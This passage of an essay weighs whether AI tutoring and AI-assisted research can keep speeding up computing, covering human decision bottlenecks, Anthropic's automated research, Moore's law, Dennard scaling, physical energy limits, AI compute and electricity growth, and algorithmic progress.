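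Human judgement might make the second case true. If a project takes 90 days of coding and experiments and 10 days of deciding what to try and what to believe, people who get 50 per cent faster at deciding finish it in 97 days instead of 100. If machines then do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, more than half of them spent on decisions, and the same improvement in people cuts it to under 16. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this is already happening at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that if half of researchers' time goes to other work that nothing can replace, even instant coding can't more than double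 their output.

The quality of people's judgement also matters, not just the hours they spend on it. Someone who picks the right experiment one time in five instead of one in ten doubles the value of everything the machines run. That gives a supporter of the loop a reasonable argument for education even now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the research group tried six leading models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

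The case against relying on judgement is that machines are getting better at it too. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. The comparison is unfair to the researchers because Anthropic chose moments when they had gone wrong, but it was equally unfair in both months, and the models still improved. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its assessment, METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too.

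Companies have good reason to remove the human bottleneck if they can. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing as putting "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their successors, at the core of Anthropic's business plan. A child who gets an excellent AI tutor in 2026 will not be designing computers until the 2040s. Her better judgement would matter to link 3 only if machines remained worse than people at choosing research directions for about 20 years. Yet the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude has already risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

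People could also remain in charge by choice. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and a society might keep such decisions for people even after machines could make them equally well. Abler people would then probably make better decisions, but the better decision is sometimes to go slower. Human ability could therefore matter a great deal to how AI develops and still add little to *b*.

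## Whether computing can keep growing

Link 4 of the human-machine loop requires that machines can still improve. If a more capable generation inherits computers that are already as good as physics, money and electricity allow, *b* is zero however talented the engineers are. The usual defence of link 4 is that computing has improved exponentially for so long, through so many changes of technology, that it will very probably continue to.

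### Kurzweil, Allen and the law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made this defence famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that computing had been getting exponentially cheaper since about 1900, long before the first chip. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each technology took over as the previous one levelled off. On this view, Moore's law describes only the fifth technology in the series, and Kurzweil was confident that computing would keep accelerating after Moore's law ended.

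*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) explains accelerating progress as a loop between people and machines, in which the methods from one stage help create the next, as when people use advanced technology to design its successor. This makes the law hard to use in defence of link 4, because it assumes that each generation of tools will keep contributing enough to speed up the next. A supporter of the human-machine loop has to prove much the same thing.

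In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that such laws can stop holding. They also argued that human-level AI would need software as well as faster hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways they thought anyone could get that software: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, science would have to speed up massively. Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down instead, because the more researchers learn about a system like the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be. They called this the "complexity brake".

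Kurzweil (2011), replying to Allen in *Kurzweil responds*, gave an example of how much software had improved. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

Kurzweil's argument about software has held up better than Allen and Greaves's. The AI systems of 2026 came from training very large networks, which did not require a detailed understanding of the brain first. But Allen and Greaves were right that a long trend need not continue, and one of the trends behind Moore's law had already ended when they wrote.

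### Why clocks stopped getting faster

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, though the H100 is also about 70 times as large. The industry kept up this pace only by hiring many more researchers.

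For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the amount of charge each transistor needs per volt. If engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and the capacitance of each falls by a factor of 1.4. If they also lower the voltage by 1.4, they can run the clock 1.4 times faster, and the four changes cancel out. The new chip has twice the transistors and a 40 per cent faster clock, and it gives off no more heat than the old one. This is Dennard scaling.

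Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. Transistors never switch off completely, and at room temperature it takes at least 0.06 volts to cut the leaking current tenfold. At very low voltages, the "on" and "off" currents are therefore too close together. Voltages stayed near one volt, and without the fall in voltage, shrinking transistors and speeding up the clock as before doubles the heat from each square millimetre. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and sold a 3.8-gigahertz version instead. The H100 runs at only 1.83 gigahertz.

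Chip makers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. The H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, or more than half a million per tick of its clock. This suits neural networks, because training them consists mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time. It helps much less with tasks whose steps must happen in order (Amdahl's law). Designers also saved energy by using less precise numbers, since a multiplier for numbers half as long needs only about a quarter of the circuitry. They can't repeat that saving many times, because a number needs at least one bit.

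Kurzweil could fairly count parallel chips as another new technology that arrived when it was needed. But computing also lost one of its main sources of improvement and has not regained it.

### Atoms, wires and heat

Transistors can't be smaller than atoms. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal is about half a nanometre wide, and estimates of the narrowest workable gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current, range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres. Present chips are further from this limit than their names suggest. In what manufacturers call a 3-nanometre process, the gates sit 48 nanometres apart, and a 2022 industry roadmap projects a spacing of 38 nanometres by 2037. That is a reduction of about a fifth in 15 years. Kurzweil had put the pace of miniaturisation at a factor of 5.6 a decade in each dimension, which would shrink the spacing 13-fold over the same period. Engineers can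 still stack transistors in layers, but heat escapes less easily from the middle of a stack.

Heat is probably the more important limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much less energy a chip of the present kind could use. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips from silicon transistors.) They added up the two main costs of a calculation, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

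energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The wires matter because a modern chip contains kilometres of them, and shrinking a wire hardly changes the charge it needs per centimetre, which has stayed roughly constant since 2007. For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose a range from the engineering literature, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per calculation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew values from these ranges at random many times to estimate the limits.

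"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of the limit for conventional chips of 4.7 × 10^15 calculations per joule on 4-bit numbers, or about 2.9 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers. The H100 manages 1.4 × 10^12 on 16-bit numbers, so conventional chips could become about 207 times more efficient than the H100 before they stop improving. The estimate is rough, with a one-SD range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, and it leaves out technologies that work differently, such as chips that compute with light. Graphics chips have recently doubled their efficiency every 2.7 years. A 207-fold improvement is less than eight doublings, so at that pace they would reach the limit in about 21 years, roughly the time the educational loop needs for one turn.

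A more basic limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release at least

*k* × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit calculation, enough to erase some 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Even a chip at Ho and colleagues' limit would use enough to erase over a million. Much of the gap exists because a calculation involves many switches and long wires, and because a transistor that worked very close to the minimum would often flip by accident.

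Landauer's bound applies only when a computer destroys information. An ordinary AND gate does this because it takes two bits and outputs one. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible inputs produced it. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than the bound. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs because they would require a substantial change in how engineers build chips.

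The last limit is finite, but too remote to be useful in engineering. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to calculate how fast a one-kilogram computer could possibly run. A system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most 4E/*h* times a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. Converting the whole kilogram to energy gives 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second, in a machine that would resemble a nuclear explosion. All the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 could together do roughly 10^22 calculations a second. That is about 28 powers of ten below Lloyd's limit, though the comparison is loose because his steps are simpler than calculations. If the chips' combined speed grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach Lloyd's limit in just over 70 years, or less than four turns of the educational loop.

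### How fast AI computing is growing

That is the current growth rate. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but this could be due to chance or a gap between chip generations. The estimate covers only new chips, but total computing power has grown at about the same rate, 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

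Most of this growth comes from buying more hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems and found that performance doubled every nine months, while power use and hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore rose by only about 26 per cent a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure for graphics chips. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If the cost of the leading system doubled every year for 20 years, it would reach about $7 quadrillion, some 60 times the world's current annual output. Companies are already straining to pay. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would overtake the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter of that year.

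Electricity is also a constraint. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would double their electricity consumption to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It expects grid connection delays and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold growth back. The projection is hard to reconcile with the current trend. If AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, AI chips alone would be using electricity at a rate of more than 1,200 terawatt-hours a year by the start of 2030.

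### The current trend over one generation

Suppose a child is born at the start of 2026 and begins designing computers 20 years later. If AI computing power grew 2.5-fold in each of those years, it would end up

2.5^20 ≈ 91 million

times as large. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, and they needed over 10 gigawatts. The table uses 10 gigawatts as the starting point and rounded figures for the world's energy use.

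| | Average power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| AI chips, January 2026 | 10 |
| After 20 years, with no gain in efficiency | 910 million |
| After 20 years, with chips 207 times as efficient | 4.4 million |
| All the electricity the world now generates | about 3,500 |
| All the energy the world now uses, including fuel | about 20,000 |

Even with every improvement that Ho and colleagues expect from conventional chips, the trend would require about 220 times as much energy as people now use. If the true limit were two standard deviations better than they estimate, at around a 5,000-fold improvement, the chips would still need nearly nine times current energy use.

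If AI could use all the world's present electricity and the full 207-fold efficiency gain were available at once, growth of 2.5-fold a year could last about 12 years. Nine years is more realistic because efficiency improves only gradually. The trend therefore can't last for one full turn of the educational loop on present technology, and limits on money or grid connections would probably slow it long before AI took all the electricity.

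No law of physics forbids using 4.4 million gigawatts, which is about 2.5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reversible chips or solar power stations in space might eventually make computing on that scale less far-fetched. But endless growth would require one of these technologies to work on an enormous scale within about a decade, and past success at replacing one technology with another does not guarantee that the next replacement will come that soon.

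### Doing more with the same chips

Better algorithms can improve AI without more hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the best, had taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. He credited algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports. About 29,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed can do 10^26 calculations in 100 days. That is only 0.2 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026.

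Part of the progress comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were nearly equal at predicting text after pretraining, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

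Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. This higher estimate also covers training after pretraining, and it measures the computing power a later model needs to match an earlier one. Matching a level of performance may be much easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it is possible and can learn from the earlier model.

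What is counted as algorithmic progress also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the gains from improving a collection of text must shrink as it approaches the best that anyone could assemble.

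These improvements reduce link 4's dependence on hardware but do not remove it, because research on algorithms takes computing power as well as labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing power for research as AI made its researchers more productive. Once Tadepalli's model allows for this, AI itself accounts for less than half of the company's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent.

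Some of the best algorithms also need a lot of hardware to work well. Export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek to weaker chips, but it trained its V3 model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million. This is good evidence that clever engineering can make up for a shortage of hardware. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. Future innovations of this type would help less if hardware stopped growing.

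*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how this can inflate estimates. A company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the second model, so the new ones look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the inflation is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their hardware has grown much. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

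### Endless growth and a large gain

Algorithmic progress must also have a limit, even if nobody knows where it is. At the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate, the computation needed to train a model would halve 30 times in 20 years, so a model that now takes 10^26 calculations would take about 10^17. A single H100 chip could do that in under two minutes at peak speed, or about four at a realistic speed. A model has to process the material it learns from, and it seems very unlikely that a few minutes on one chip would be enough to learn everything a present model knows. Better algorithms can postpone the point at which hardware becomes the constraint, perhaps by a great deal, but they can't keep improving at this rate for many generations either.

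An endless spiral, in which each generation builds machines that make the next one more intelligent, therefore looks impossible, because it needs unlimited growth and every known route to better computers has some limit. Kurzweil (2006), whose name is most closely associated with runaway progress, doesn't claim that growth would be endless. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, where density is finite but high enough to make it hard to see past.

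A large but finite gain needs much less. With the present electricity supply and Ho and colleagues' 207-fold efficiency gain, AI computing power could grow about 72,000-fold, or 16 more doublings. If each doubling raised average ability by 0.04 SD, the figure we get by crediting computers with the entire Flynn effect, 16 doublings would add about 0.65 SD, or 10 IQ points. That would be a big change for a whole population, as large as the Flynn effect produced in about three decades. But computers would have to raise ability far more than the trials suggest, and each doubling would have to help as much as the one before.

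Teaching may not need so much more hardware. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to roughly one H100 for every hundred schoolchildren, and one chip can run many conversations at once. Pupils with access to Khanmigo seldom asked it anything, and a thousand times more computing power would not by itself have changed that.
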